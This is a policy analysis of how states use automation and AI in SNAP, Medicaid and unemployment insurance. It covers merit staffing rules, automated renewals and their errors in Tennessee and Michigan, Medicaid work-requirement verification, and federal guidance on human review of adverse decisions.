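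Accountability is the strongest part of this argument. When a public employee decides a case, the agency has to answer for the decision, but when a vendor is involved, the parties can dispute who was at fault, as Indiana and IBM did for about a decade. The neutrality argument is weaker than it used to be. Civil-service rules protect a worker from a politician's demands, but under H.R. 1 the state may have to pay more if its error rate is high, and managers can pass that pressure on to merit staff too.

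FRAC also says that automated systems cannot replicate this work without substantial risk to accuracy. The Indiana record is better evidence for the warning about fragmented work than for a judgment on current AI. Software can now read a pay stub far better than it could in 2007, but that improvement does not determine who is responsible when a document never reaches the file.

The first argument for relaxing the rule is delay. Georgia had a backlog of more than 46,000 SNAP applications when federal regulators told it that it was "severely out of compliance", according to Route Fifty (2024). That backlog built up while the merit rule was in force. For a family with no money for food, an approval two months late does some of the same harm as a wrongful denial.

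States also face financial pressure, because since 1 October 2026 they have had to pay 75% of the cost of running SNAP, up from 50%. Arkansas Advocates for Children and Families, which explains the change in *SNAP Enrollment Decreases Likely to Worsen Food Insecurity Crisis in Arkansas* (2026), put the loss to Arkansas's human services department at \$18 million and expected it to mean fewer staff. A caseworker whose salary and overhead come to \$80,000 now costs the state \$60,000 instead of \$40,000. FNS enforces the merit rule mainly by withholding the federal share, so a smaller share also weakens its enforcement.

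APHSA's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), submitted to the White House as comments on AI policy, asked the government to let states use both non-merit staff and automation for eligibility and certification, and to abolish the major-change requirement. The association argued that USDA's reading of the merit rule prevents the use of AI and bots. This overstates the limits on bots, given the uses FNS has acknowledged, but is closer to the truth for AI, since a state must get permission before it can begin a trial. APHSA's proposal would remove the notice through which FNS learns of a new tool, although the same letter calls for stricter oversight of AI that helps determine eligibility.

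Backlogs are a good reason to automate the work around a decision, as Georgia's recertification bot does, but a weaker reason to automate the decision itself. Once the file is complete, a worker may need only a few minutes to decide a straightforward case.

### Approvals and rule changes since the memo

Little is publicly known about how FNS has used its approval power. Route Fifty reported that Georgia won approval to use AI to help caseworkers with certification. The January 2024 memo describes Georgia's recertification tool as robotic process automation, so Route Fifty may have been calling the same tool AI. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (June 2026) reported that Florida lawmakers had provided for an AI system to check SNAP eligibility. Under the memo, Florida would need FNS's approval before using it. FNS does not appear to have announced any refusals.

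The staffing rule is less secure than it was in 2024. In March 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal merit-system standards, told states that those standards do not require a particular staffing method. States could choose between their own employees and contractors unless another statute or regulation restricted that choice. Whether SNAP law restricts it depends on how one reads the Act, which requires certification staff to be employed in accordance with merit standards. If those standards allow contractors, a state could argue that the Act does too.

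North Carolina has interpreted the guidance cautiously. The NC Department of Health and Human Services' *Merit Based Requirements for Eligibility Determination Functions for FNS SNAP* (2025), a letter to county directors, allows counties to use people whom another county hired through a merit system, even if they now work through a contract agency or as temporary staff. Retired merit employees may also qualify. The state has thus widened the pool of eligible workers while still requiring that they were hired through a merit system at some point.

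USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), a memo of 14 May, says that FNS is still reviewing how OPM's guidance fits with the Act. In the meantime, FNS invites states to propose demonstration projects in which non-merit staff carry out certification. A state needs a demonstration project only to do something the Act does not allow, so the invitation implies that FNS still treats the old rule as binding. FNS does not appear to have announced any approved projects.

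Congress may change the rule directly. The farm bill that the House passed in 2026 would let states hire contractors for SNAP certification. Senator Pete Ricketts' *Ricketts Introduces Bill to Improve SNAP Efficiency* (2026), which announced a Senate version, lists the conditions: temporary or seasonal staff shortages, health emergencies and natural disasters. Representative Don Bacon's *Bacon and Rouzer Introduce Bill to Help with SNAP Backlogs* (2025) presents the House bill, which he sponsored, as a way to clear backlogs, with the contract ending once the backlog is gone. FRAC considers the safeguards nominal and objects that the House text would exempt the use of contractors from major-change notice. How much the conditions limit contracting depends largely on how "temporary" is interpreted, because a state with chronic vacancies could describe each year's shortage that way.

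The Senate Agriculture Committee rejected its own farm bill in August in a dispute over states' share of SNAP costs (Roll Call, *Farm bill rejected in partisan split over food stamp cost-sharing*, 2026). On 6 December, leaders of the two chambers' agriculture committees released a negotiated text, which they hope will get a vote before the end of the year (MPR News, *U.S. farm bill text released, calls for food-aid program renewal*, 2026). Early coverage mentioned anti-fraud measures and a two-year delay in charging states for benefits, but did not make clear whether the contractor provision was still in the text.

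If it has, the effect could also extend to software. Under the automation memo, a state only has to give notice before using bots for functions open to non-merit staff. Once contractors can certify households during a shortage, a state could argue that bots can too. FNS would have good grounds to refuse, since the bill is about hiring people, but it would have to rewrite its memo to make that clear.

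## Automated decisions in Medicaid

A state's computer system can approve a family's Medicaid coverage without anyone looking at the case, whereas in SNAP, FNS requires bots to stop just before a household is certified. Both programs have merit staffing rules, but Medicaid's limits which organizations may determine eligibility. States can delegate these determinations only to government agencies that maintain merit personnel standards, as CMS (2026) restated in its rule on work requirements. The Medicaid staffing rule does not require an employee of such an agency to make each determination personally.

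Medicaid law relies on records rather than the interviews used in SNAP. Federal funding also encourages automation by covering 90% of the cost of designing and building Medicaid computer systems and 75% of the cost of running them, compared with half of most other administrative costs.

### From data match to approval

At application, an automated determination usually runs like this:

1. **Data match.** The system sends the applicant's details to the Federal Data Services Hub, an exchange run by CMS that gives states access to Social Security, Treasury and Homeland Security records. It also checks the state's own sources, such as wage records.
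2. **Comparison.** The system tests whether the records are "reasonably compatible" with the application. Income figures need not match exactly. If both are below the limit, the difference does not matter.
3. **Rule check.** The system compares the facts with the criteria for each eligibility category, of which a state may have dozens.
4. **Result.** If everything fits, the system approves coverage and issues a notice. Otherwise the state asks the applicant for the missing information.

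Agencies call this real-time determination when it finishes while the applicant is still online or soon afterward.

An ex parte renewal uses the same logic, but the state starts it, and the enrollee may not know it is happening. CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023), a letter to state Medicaid directors, describes the process. If the data are sufficient, the state tells the enrollee the result and the basis for it, and the enrollee need not sign or return anything unless some of the information is wrong. If they are not, the state may request only what is missing. Enrollees under the tax-based income rules get a form with the known details filled in and at least 30 days to return it. People who qualify through age or disability get a "reasonable period" to respond, and the state may send them a blank form.

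### What must happen before coverage ends

A state may not end Medicaid coverage based on database information alone. It must first let the enrollee dispute the data and provide other information. It must also consider every other basis for eligibility, since someone whose income is now too high for one category may still qualify through a disability. If the enrollee does not qualify on any basis, the state must send notice at least 10 days before coverage ends. Coverage continues until the state finds the enrollee ineligible or the enrollee fails to provide the information it needed. An enrollee who lost coverage for not returning the renewal form generally has 90 days to send it in and have the state reconsider.

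CMS strengthened some of these protections in 2024, for example by giving applicants a minimum time to answer requests for information. H.R. 1 bars CMS from enforcing many of those changes until October 2034. In June 2026, CMS restored the older versions of the rules it needed for the work requirement.

None of these provisions requires a person to perform any step before a fair hearing. A state can program its system to send the form, count the days, issue the notice and close the case. The duty to consider every other basis for eligibility is the hardest to automate, because evidence of a disability may be in a medical file that the system cannot read.

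### The 2023 renewal error

Suppose a mother and two children all have Medicaid, and the state's data show that the children still qualify but leave the mother's eligibility in doubt. The system should renew the children immediately and send a form about the mother only. In many states, the system instead treated the household as a single case. It sent a form covering all three and, if nobody returned it, ended coverage for all three.

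The error did the most harm to the people most likely to qualify. CMS put the median income limit for children at 255% of the federal poverty level, while the limit for most adults was 133% or lower. A family's income could therefore be far too high for the mother to keep Medicaid but well within the children's limit.

The roughly 30 states involved estimated that they had wrongly disenrolled a total of about 500,000 people (KFF's *Understanding Medicaid Ex Parte Renewals During the Unwinding*). Maryland reinstated 5,153 children who might have been affected and backdated their coverage to the day they lost it (Maryland Matters' *Federal officials warn of inappropriate Medicaid terminations* (2023)).

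CMS said the states had violated longstanding regulations. NAMD, the association of state Medicaid directors, replied that the issue "has not emerged previously". Both statements may be accurate. States suspended annual renewals and most disenrollments from March 2020 until April 2023 and then had about a year to renew everyone, so a fault that once affected a few families each month could affect thousands.

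As in Indiana, a worker's final check might not have helped, because the file would only have confirmed that a form was missing. It would have been more useful to check whether the state had needed the form.

Under one of CMS's temporary remedies, when a household did not respond, the state had to go back through its members and manually renew anyone whose data already showed eligibility. This kind of human review is useful because the reviewer looks at evidence the system ignored. CMS recognized that the remedy might be unworkable for states with many affected families, so it let them pause renewals or extend coverage for up to 12 months instead. All states had to test their renewal logic, which should have happened earlier. An analyst could have found the fault before launch by running a few invented families through the system, for much less than the cost of reviewing every case afterward.

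### Tennessee's eligibility system in court

In 2019, Tennessee's Medicaid program, TennCare, launched an eligibility system built by the consulting firm Deloitte. It replaced two systems that could not make automated decisions. Before the pandemic, TennCare processed about 100,000 annual renewals a month and another 200,000 checks prompted by new information, too many for staff to examine each closely.

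People who lost coverage sued TennCare's director in a class action, *A.M.C. v. Smith*. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), issued after a five-day trial, the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee ruled for the plaintiffs on many of their claims under the Medicaid Act, the Due Process Clause and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The court concluded that programming errors and design defects had kept the system from consistently considering every category in which a person might qualify. The court's holdings do not prohibit a state from letting software decide.

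Some of the worst errors affected former recipients of Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal cash benefit for people with low incomes who are elderly or disabled. Several Medicaid categories protect people whose SSI has ended. For months, the system did not reliably load the data that identified them, so it found them ineligible. Until 2020, workers were supposed to look up the missing data by hand in a separate feed, but the court found that they "did not consistently do" so.

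This was human review, but the screen staff used was incomplete and gave no sign that anything was missing, so they had to know to look elsewhere. In 2023, after the early faults, an employee made a similar mistake. The employee looked for an indicator for Patrick Guyton, a disabled man, in the "normal place", did not find it, and wrongly concluded that he belonged in a different category. The state later conceded the error. In another case that year, a TennCare worker made an error that the software did not cause, ending coverage without notice for Curtis Amos, a paralyzed man who needed 11 hours of nursing a day.

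DiJuana Davis and her five children lost Medicaid coverage in August 2019 because of an error that nobody inside TennCare could see. While moving old records into the new system, TennCare merged her family with another that had the same case number. It then sent her mail to the wrong address, received no reply, and ended the family's coverage. A call-center worker incorrectly told her that she could only reapply. TennCare restored the coverage in October, after reviewing her claim that it had sent her notices to the wrong address. By then she had missed a surgery that TennCare had already approved, and she could not reschedule it because she was pregnant. She later had serious complications that the surgery would have prevented.

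TennCare could not tell which other families it had put in the wrong household, so it relied mainly on them to catch these errors by appealing or reapplying. Enrollees were badly equipped to do this, since more than 179,000 people received notices that cited a 95-page set of regulations instead of the specific rule behind the decision.

A worker assigned to review the Davis family's termination might also have missed the problem, since the file would have shown an unanswered letter. But TennCare could have searched for duplicate case numbers before transferring the data, or phoned before dropping a family of six that had suddenly stopped replying. One repair TennCare made in 2020 was an additional data check. When records suggest that someone's SSI has ended, it now confirms this with the Social Security Administration before relying on the records.

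TennCare's director blamed the errors on the system "receiving inaccurate data, worker error, or some other systems defect", according to *Federal court*, a news story on the site of NCLEJ, a legal group representing the plaintiffs. That list is reasonable, but it also means that neither the software nor the staff could be relied on to catch the other's mistakes.

The ruling established liability but did not order a remedy. In its *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024), the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee clarified that the decision was neither final nor appealable. The court told the parties to try mediation before it considered relief, according to the Tennessee Justice Center, which represents the plaintiffs.

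### What data can show 80 hours of work

H.R. 1 will require state Medicaid systems to check work hours and other activities, which most have never measured. From 1 January 2027, many adults aged 19 to 64 must show 80 hours a month of work, community service or a work program, or at least half-time study. They can also combine activities or qualify with income of \$580 a month, which is 80 hours at the federal minimum wage of \$7.25. The requirement applies in 43 states and the District of Columbia, according to CMS's fact sheet *Medicaid Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals Interim Final Rule* (2026). It mainly affects the group that became eligible when states expanded Medicaid, about 20 million people in 2025. Most of them will also have to renew their coverage every six months instead of every year.

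H.R. 1 tells states to use reliable data before asking people for proof, and CMS's interim final rule of June 2026 explains how. Some grounds are much easier to find in a database than others:

| Ground | Records that may show it | Where they fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work | Income data the state already uses | Often give dollars but not hours |
| Half-time study | Student databases and state colleges | May omit community colleges and vocational courses |
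| Community service | Usually none | The organization has to confirm the hours |
| Parent of a child under 14 | Household details on file | The state's definition of a parent may differ |
| Family caregiver | Rarely any | Care is personal and unpaid |
| Veteran with a total disability | Department of Veterans Affairs records | A state may have no connection to them |
| Medical frailty | Medicaid claims from the past 12 months | New applicants may have none, and claims arrive late |

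Income is the easiest ground to automate. If the data show \$580 a month, the state usually needs nothing more. If they show less, and do not show hours, the state may divide the income by \$7.25 to estimate the hours. It must then add other activities. For part-time study, CMS counts three hours a week for each credit and 4.33 weeks in a month. A woman who earns \$380 a month and takes a three-credit course therefore has

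$$\frac{380}{7.25} + (3 \times 3 \times 4.33) \approx 52 + 39 = 91 \text{ hours}.$$

The two activities meet the requirement only when combined. Ordinary rules-based software can do this calculation without AI if the state obtains both records and chooses to convert income into hours. Otherwise, the woman may have to submit documents to prove that she meets the requirement.

CMS requires states to check more than the ground on which a person qualified last time. If a person's wages no longer appear in the data, the state must look for schooling, service and exemptions before asking the person for information. It must also try to determine whether the person is exempt before checking their hours. Once the state has verified compliance, it can stop looking unless it has information suggesting an exemption.

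### Medical frailty

Medical frailty is the hardest exemption to automate. Under the June rule, a state must verify that a person has a qualifying condition and that the condition significantly impairs their ability to meet the requirement. A diagnosis code in a claim can establish the condition more easily than the impairment, because two people with the same diagnosis may differ in whether they can hold a job.

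CMS reviewed state algorithms that use people's claims to score the severity of their conditions, and said states could treat a score above a threshold as evidence of frailty. But a state may not conclude from a lack of claims, or from claims without the codes on its list, that someone is not frail. It must let the person provide other evidence. This protects people who have just become ill, or who saw no doctor because they had no insurance.

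The protection weakens in 2028. Until then, states may accept a person's own statement about frailty. From January 2028, they may do so only once during a continuous period of enrollment. At the next renewal, the state must find supporting data or require documents. CMS reasons that people will by then have used their coverage to see a doctor, which should leave a record. That assumption fails if the person could not get an appointment. The June text also predates an October 2026 court ruling on medical frailty, and states must read the two together.

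### What happens when the data fall short

If the state cannot verify that a person has complied or is exempt, it must send a notice of noncompliance. Despite its name, the notice is closer to a request for information, according to CMS, and does not mean the state has found that the person broke the rule. The person has 30 days to respond and, if already enrolled, keeps coverage during that time.

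At renewal, a state can send this notice with the renewal form or send it later, only if the form doesn't resolve the question. Waiting gives the enrollee two periods of at least 30 days and may reduce the number of notices, but it lengthens renewals, which already take most states 60 to 90 days. With six-month renewals, a state may begin checking someone who has been enrolled for only about three months.

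Suppose the state dates the notice 1 March. CMS presumes that it arrives five days later, so the 30 days run out in early April. If the enrollee has not shown compliance and does not qualify on another basis, the state must end coverage by 31 May, after the usual advance notice. The enrollee can reapply at any time. But someone who is ineligible for Medicaid only because of the work requirement also cannot get the tax credits that make private insurance affordable, so a missing record can leave them without either.

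Until the end of 2027, states can choose whether to require documents or accept other information when the data are insufficient. After that, they must generally require documents that are reasonably available. A pay stub usually is available, but a daughter who looks after her disabled father is unlikely to have anything comparable, and CMS requires states to accept other information from people like her. Someone has to decide whether her account is sufficient, and a trained worker could help most with that decision.

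States that are not ready have an optional enforcement grace period to June 2027. CMS can also grant an exemption, lasting until the end of 2028 at the latest, to states that show a good-faith effort, though it expected only about ten to apply and about two to succeed.

### What the rule leaves to software and staff

CMS discusses automation but does not mention artificial intelligence in the parts of the rule on verification, noncompliance and the role of health plans. States can obtain records through an automated connection or have a worker retrieve them, and CMS expects states to keep "automating manual processes" after the launch. The claims-scoring algorithms come closest to AI, but any with hand-written scoring rules would not meet the federal definition of AI.

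Those parts of the rule require a record that an auditor can follow, which helps reconstruct errors but does not prevent them. They do not require a worker to review a failed data match before the notice goes out, or to look at the case before coverage ends.

CMS bars the private health plans that cover most Medicaid enrollees, and contractors with a financial relationship to those plans, from determining whether someone has met the work requirement. A plan may share data that help show that a member is frail, but it cannot send the formal notice of noncompliance. A vendor can still build the software that makes the determination for the state agency, as Deloitte did in Tennessee. The restriction therefore addresses conflicts of interest more than the absence of a human decision-maker.

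Private groups have also started to offer advice. The Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit whose members include health systems and technology companies, produced guides in 2026 on enrollment and adjudication. Such guides can influence how states design human review, but they cannot create a legal duty to provide it.

### Whether AI will prevent losses or speed them up

The best argument for AI in Medicaid is that states will have too much evidence for workers to search. CMS tells states to consider every ground for compliance or exemption, including those an enrollee never mentioned. Software can read a year of medical claims for each of several thousand people, which a worker cannot do. It can also extract hours from a photographed pay stub or connect two records that spell a name differently. Each successful match spares someone a form, a step at which many eligible people lose coverage.

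The opposing argument is that states will use the same speed to close cases. Six-month renewals will double how often a mistake like the one in 2023 can happen. People with informal jobs, unpaid caring duties or a recent illness also leave the fewest records, so a system that relies heavily on records will most often fail to recognize them. Better AI can search existing records more thoroughly but cannot find hours that nobody recorded.

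The consequences of an error depend on what a state does when its search finds nothing. If the software can only approve coverage, its errors mostly leave ineligible people enrolled until the next check, which costs public money but does not interrupt anyone's treatment. If the software can also end coverage, a missing record can cause an eligible person to miss an operation. The frailty rule already reflects this difference, since a state can use claims to support an exemption but cannot refuse one because claims are absent. For most other grounds, the state sends a notice when data are missing, and a person who does not respond loses coverage.

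A state could have workers review only the cases that are about to close. If all 20 million people in the expansion group renewed twice a year, states would run 40 million checks. If the data were insufficient in 10% of those checks and half of the affected enrollees did not reply, there would be 2 million closures a year. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 500,000 hours, or roughly 260 full-time workers. The real rates could be several times higher, but the work would still be modest compared with reviewing every renewal. Reviewers would need access to the underlying records and permission to renew coverage. Otherwise, they would only confirm that a reply was missing.

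States may have little incentive to pay for this. CMS plans to compare states' results and may treat an unusually large share of exempt people as a sign of program integrity problems, which can lead to corrective action. If a state has unusually many procedural terminations, CMS says it will assess whether more outreach is needed. A state official deciding how readily the software should grant exemptions could reasonably conclude that granting too many is riskier for the state than granting too few.

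## Why a person must approve each denial or cut

Medicaid rules allow a computer to close a case that no worker has looked at. In its 2024 framework for nutrition programs, USDA advised states not to let AI do the same. This advice is the clearest federal statement that a person should approve a denial before it takes effect, but it is not binding and does not cover software that does not count as AI.

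### What USDA and HHS recommend

According to section 3.3 of the framework, AI systems "should not directly make adverse decisions". USDA's examples are denying eligibility, reducing or ending benefits, disqualifying vendors and imposing penalties. AI may inform such decisions, but a person should validate each recommendation and be accountable for the action. That person needs appropriate training and the authority to override or change the decision.

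If an AI system assesses 5,000 cases overnight and recommends closing 400, a trained worker should review each of the 400. It is not enough for a caseworker or system administrator to check that the batch process ran.

The HHS plan has no equivalent rule. It comes closest when it tells states that they "should consider" which decisions could significantly affect people's rights or safety, and provide extra human oversight for those. Denials would surely qualify, but the plan does not specify what the oversight should involve or whether it should come before the decision. It mentions human approval of AI recommendations only as a way to reduce some risks. It also warns that oversight should not "completely negate the benefits sought from the technology".

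| Subject | USDA | HHS |
|---|---|---|
| AI making an adverse decision by itself | "Should not" | Top risk tier if the law allows it, but no advice against it |
| A person approving each recommended denial | "Should" | One way to reduce "some risks" |
| Telling people about the decision | "Must" explain the main reasons | "Strongly encourages" notifying them |
| Appeals | "Must" provide a process, in which a person "should" consider the case first | "Strongly encourages" providing one |

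USDA used "must" for explanations and appeals, which program law already required in some form, and "should" for human approval of denials, which program law did not generally require. In SNAP, the binding requirement is still the merit staffing rule.

### Why denials get more protection than approvals

USDA's rule gives AI more freedom to approve benefits than to deny them. The best justification is that a wrong denial usually hurts a household more than a wrong approval does.

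Wrongly withholding \$500 a month in SNAP benefits can do more harm than wrongly paying the same amount. A family that qualifies for SNAP may have no savings to replace a month of groceries, and back payments arrive after the month is over. The state is also more likely to discover a wrong approval, because it keeps checking the household's records. After a denial it usually stops checking, and the family has to appeal or reapply.

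Human review takes time, so it is worth doing when

$$p \times d \times H > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, $d$ is the chance that the reviewer notices, $H$ is the harm the error would do and $c$ is the cost of the review. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, reviewers catch half of those and each review costs \$10, review is worthwhile when an error would do more than \$400 of harm. A wrong denial could easily exceed that in the first month.

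The main objection is that wrong approvals hurt households too. SNAP recipients generally have to repay overpayments, even when the agency made the mistake. USDA acknowledged this problem in a footnote and advised that a person should also review decisions that are not adverse but would cause harm if wrong. Its example is approving an applicant for benefits that the applicant must repay if the approval was a mistake.

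Read literally, the footnote covers every SNAP approval, since any approval could lead to an overpayment. The asymmetry between approvals and denials or cuts then almost disappears in SNAP, where merit staff must certify households anyway. It matters more in Medicaid, where states can renew coverage automatically but must take several further steps before ending it.

### How Michigan automated fraud findings

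The main historical evidence for requiring human approval comes from unemployment insurance, which states run under the Department of Labor's oversight. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to find fraud and collect penalties. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, described how it worked:

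1. MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with the benefits people claimed, and flagged discrepancies.
2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 days on paper.
3. If the claimant did not reply in time, the result was a default finding of intentional misrepresentation. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the person denied giving false information on purpose.
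4. MiDAS issued notices demanding the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment. It could then intercept tax refunds, and the agency could garnish wages.

Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS had no means of determining whether anyone had intended to mislead the agency.

Many of the discrepancies were not real, because employers reported wages by quarter and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earned \$6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits. Averaging assigns her \$500 every week, including the seven weeks she earned nothing, so her truthful claims look false.

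Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in June 2013. About 10 months later, the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she had little reason to check by then. She did not answer, and in May 2015 the agency found that she had committed fraud. It billed her for \$7,095 in benefits and a \$28,380 penalty. Cahoo later admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, but ignoring an email is not evidence of fraud.

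### How many of the findings were wrong

In late 2016, Michigan reported that 93% of the fraud findings it had re-examined were wrong (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016), or 20,965 of 22,427 (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*, 2017).

That was a partial result. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures for all 62,784 findings that people had not appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reported that the agency reversed about 44,000 findings altogether and set out to refund \$20.8 million.

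The number of people wrongly accused may be closer to 35,000 than to the figure of about 40,000 that news accounts often give, as Blake does. The agency had earlier used 40,000 for everyone whose case was under review, and later raised that total to 49,910. The estimate of 35,000 comes from subtracting the roughly 30% of findings that the agency upheld.

Some people still owed money after a reversal. According to the agency, most reversals involved people who had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. This gives some support to the objection about wrong approvals, because the overpayment came before the false accusation that multiplied the debt.

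### Whether staff involvement helped

In the other 22,589 cases, the computer started the case and then referred it to an investigator. The agency reversed 44% of those findings, about half the rate for the computer alone. This is the best available comparison, but it does not show that investigators halved the error rate, because the agency did not assign cases at random and investigators may have received cases with stronger evidence. Staff could also make findings by following the same decision rules as MiDAS.

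The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), helps explain the errors that remained in cases with staff involvement. It covers 14,454 of these cases, of which the agency had reversed 6,872. In 72% of the reversals, the original finding relied on averaged wages, a practice the Department of Labor had since disallowed, so an investigator who followed the agency's policy would still have accused innocent people. Only about 13% of the cases reviewed were reversed for other reasons.

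In another 15% of the reversals, the agency contacted the claimant and obtained new information. Calling claimants before accusing them might have prevented some of those errors.

The Michigan figures are therefore strong evidence against letting software make fraud findings on its own, but weaker evidence that adding a person is enough. A consulting firm, CSG, had advised the agency to have MiDAS recommend decisions for an examiner to review. But an examiner who disagreed with MiDAS would have needed a manager's approval, so the proposal would not have met USDA's later standard that reviewers should have authority to override.

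USDA's rule would not have covered MiDAS either, because the framework excludes software that runs on rules written by people. The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" because it ran on "logic trees", which are rules of this kind. The framework also excludes Texas's bot for closing the cases of people reported dead. A state could therefore run another MiDAS without departing from the rule on adverse decisions.

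### Losing benefits without a clear decision

USDA's rule is easiest to apply when AI recommends a denial and a worker accepts or rejects it. But people can also lose benefits through inaction, delay or a missed request.

An AI tool that ranks SNAP applications might leave a complicated one at the bottom of the queue for weeks. The definition of AI risk that USDA took from OMB includes a system that "silently declines to take an action". Yet under the rule on adverse decisions, a worker has nothing to approve, because nobody has recommended a denial. The family can complain that the state missed its 30-day deadline, but only after going without help.

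Fraud checks can cause the same problem on a much larger scale. As of December 2022, Michigan's unemployment agency had made no payments in nearly 80% of about 800,000 open fraud investigations, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's account of a state audit. Some of those claims were probably fraudulent, but honest claimants with open cases had no denial to appeal.

The Department of Labor partly addresses this problem. If someone is already receiving unemployment benefits and the state cannot resolve a question before the next payment is due, it must presume the person is still eligible and pay. Neither HHS nor USDA recommends a similar default for cases that AI has flagged, although Medicaid law keeps coverage in place during a renewal.

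A request for documents is not an adverse action, but it can lead to one if the household does not reply. USDA describes procedural denials as "implicit actions" that require an explanation. Because this description appears in the passage on explanations, a state could argue that the approval rule does not cover procedural denials. The better reading is that a person should approve a procedural denial if AI prompted the request. The reviewer should ask whether the state needed the document and whether the request reached the household. Michigan's default findings show what can happen when the only check is whether the deadline has passed.

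Fraud scores are harder to classify because they may only determine which cases an investigator opens. If the investigator then finds an undeclared job and confirms it with the employer, the denial rests on that evidence. If the file contains little besides the score, the denial rests on the score, even if a person signs it. In Michigan, eligibility staff make the SNAP decisions, but the question of what a denial rests on could still arise with the tool the state now uses to flag cases, described in States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026).

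The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act sets firmer rules for certain data matches with federal databases. Before a state agency cuts or denies federal benefits because of such a match, it must independently verify the information, notify the person and allow time to contest it. These rules apply whether or not the software counts as AI. The U.S. Department of Labor told unemployment agencies in *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 1-16* (2015) that their staff must do the verifying, even if the Act does not cover the match.

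### Laws that require a person to decide

The same letter prohibits automated fraud findings in unemployment insurance. The department reasoned that agency staff must make the decision because someone has to judge credibility and intent when accounts conflict.

Michigan had disputed this. When a Labor official warned the agency in September 2015, its director replied that staff had found no such limit in the rules, according to a later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. The agency had already turned off automatic fraud decisions that August, but the lack of an explicit rule still mattered in court. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled for the agency's supervisors because the plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law. But the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that about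 40,000 workers could sue the state itself, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022).

At the end of 2016, Michigan amended its unemployment law to bar the agency from basing a fraud finding solely on a discrepancy identified by a computer (Michigan Legislature, *Enrolled House Bill No. 4982*, 2016). An employee or agent must "examine the facts and independently determine" that the violation was intentional. The district court described the ban as current law in December 2020.

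Michigan's law goes further than USDA's advice because it is binding and applies to simple rules as well as AI. It also requires the employee to reach a separate conclusion from the facts. USDA asks a worker to validate a recommendation, which leaves room for automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily. To address the faulty evidence, the legislature also required weekly wage information from the employer to prove fraud based on unreported earnings, for benefit years starting in May 2017 or later. But the law covers only unemployment insurance, not SNAP or Medicaid.

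New York initially adopted a much broader rule. In December 2024, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act* (LOADinG Act). As first enacted, *N.Y. State Tech. Law § 402* barred state agencies from using automated decision-making to deliver public assistance without "continued and operational meaningful human review". The Act covered software that used algorithms to automate, support or replace human decisions, whether or not it was AI. It applied equally to approvals and denials.

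An earlier version of the bill, New York State Legislature's *A. 9430--A*, set a looser standard for individual cases than USDA's. It defined meaningful review as "review or oversight" by trained people with authority to alter the decision, so an agency could have argued that supervising the system as a whole was enough. That is close to the batch monitoring that USDA rejects.

New York amended the law on 14 February 2025, as Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended* reported, before the section on human review was due to take effect that December. Accounts conflict on what remains. The teachers' union NYSUT (2025) wrote that the amended law requires human review of automated decision-making systems that use AI. But *New York's LOADinG Act*, an analysis by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, says that the accountability requirements were repealed and only the job protections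 are still in force. That analysis is probably more current, because it describes those protections as binding most public employers in the state, while NYSUT was still urging legislators to expand them.

New York therefore probably no longer has a general requirement for human review of benefits decisions. The surviving provisions stop agencies from using automation to displace employees or take over their duties, but they do not require a caseworker to review a denial.

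## What makes human review effective

Having a person sign off on a denial protects the applicant only if that person can tell when the software's recommendation is wrong and is free to reject it. At Michigan's unemployment agency, investigators took part in thousands of fraud findings that the agency later reversed. HHS and USDA both list conditions for effective review, and researchers have tested how caseworkers and other public employees respond when software gives them bad advice.

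### The conditions both departments name

USDA and HHS warn that poorly designed oversight can become a "rubber stamp". In nearly the same words, they describe reviewers who:

- understand how the AI system works, what an accurate decision looks like and which errors they should be looking for
- can do the task without the system, such as calculating a household's benefit
- have a workload that leaves time for the expected scrutiny
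- have the authority to override or change the decision
- can report patterns of error for someone else to analyze and fix

The most concrete factor in effective review is the reviewer's ability to calculate a benefit unaided. If a tool overlooks \$200 of deductible child care costs, the household's SNAP benefit is \$60 a month too low. The lower figure looks plausible, so only a reviewer who checks the deductions will find the mistake.

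Reporting errors matters because each reviewer sees only a small share of the cases. A worker might correct the same kind of pay stub misreading for ten families while colleagues approve it in other cases.

USDA treats automation bias as a human tendency. HHS also attributes it to workplace conditions, such as policies that set too fast a pace for meaningful review and practices that penalize employees for questioning a system's outputs. HHS's account is more useful to managers because they can change these policies and practices more easily than employees' mental habits.

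### Testing review by watching it

Both documents recommend that agencies regularly observe these processes in real conditions to see how much automation bias affects them. A written procedure may require reviewers to open every pay stub, but a manager has to watch the work to learn whether they do so when the queue is long.

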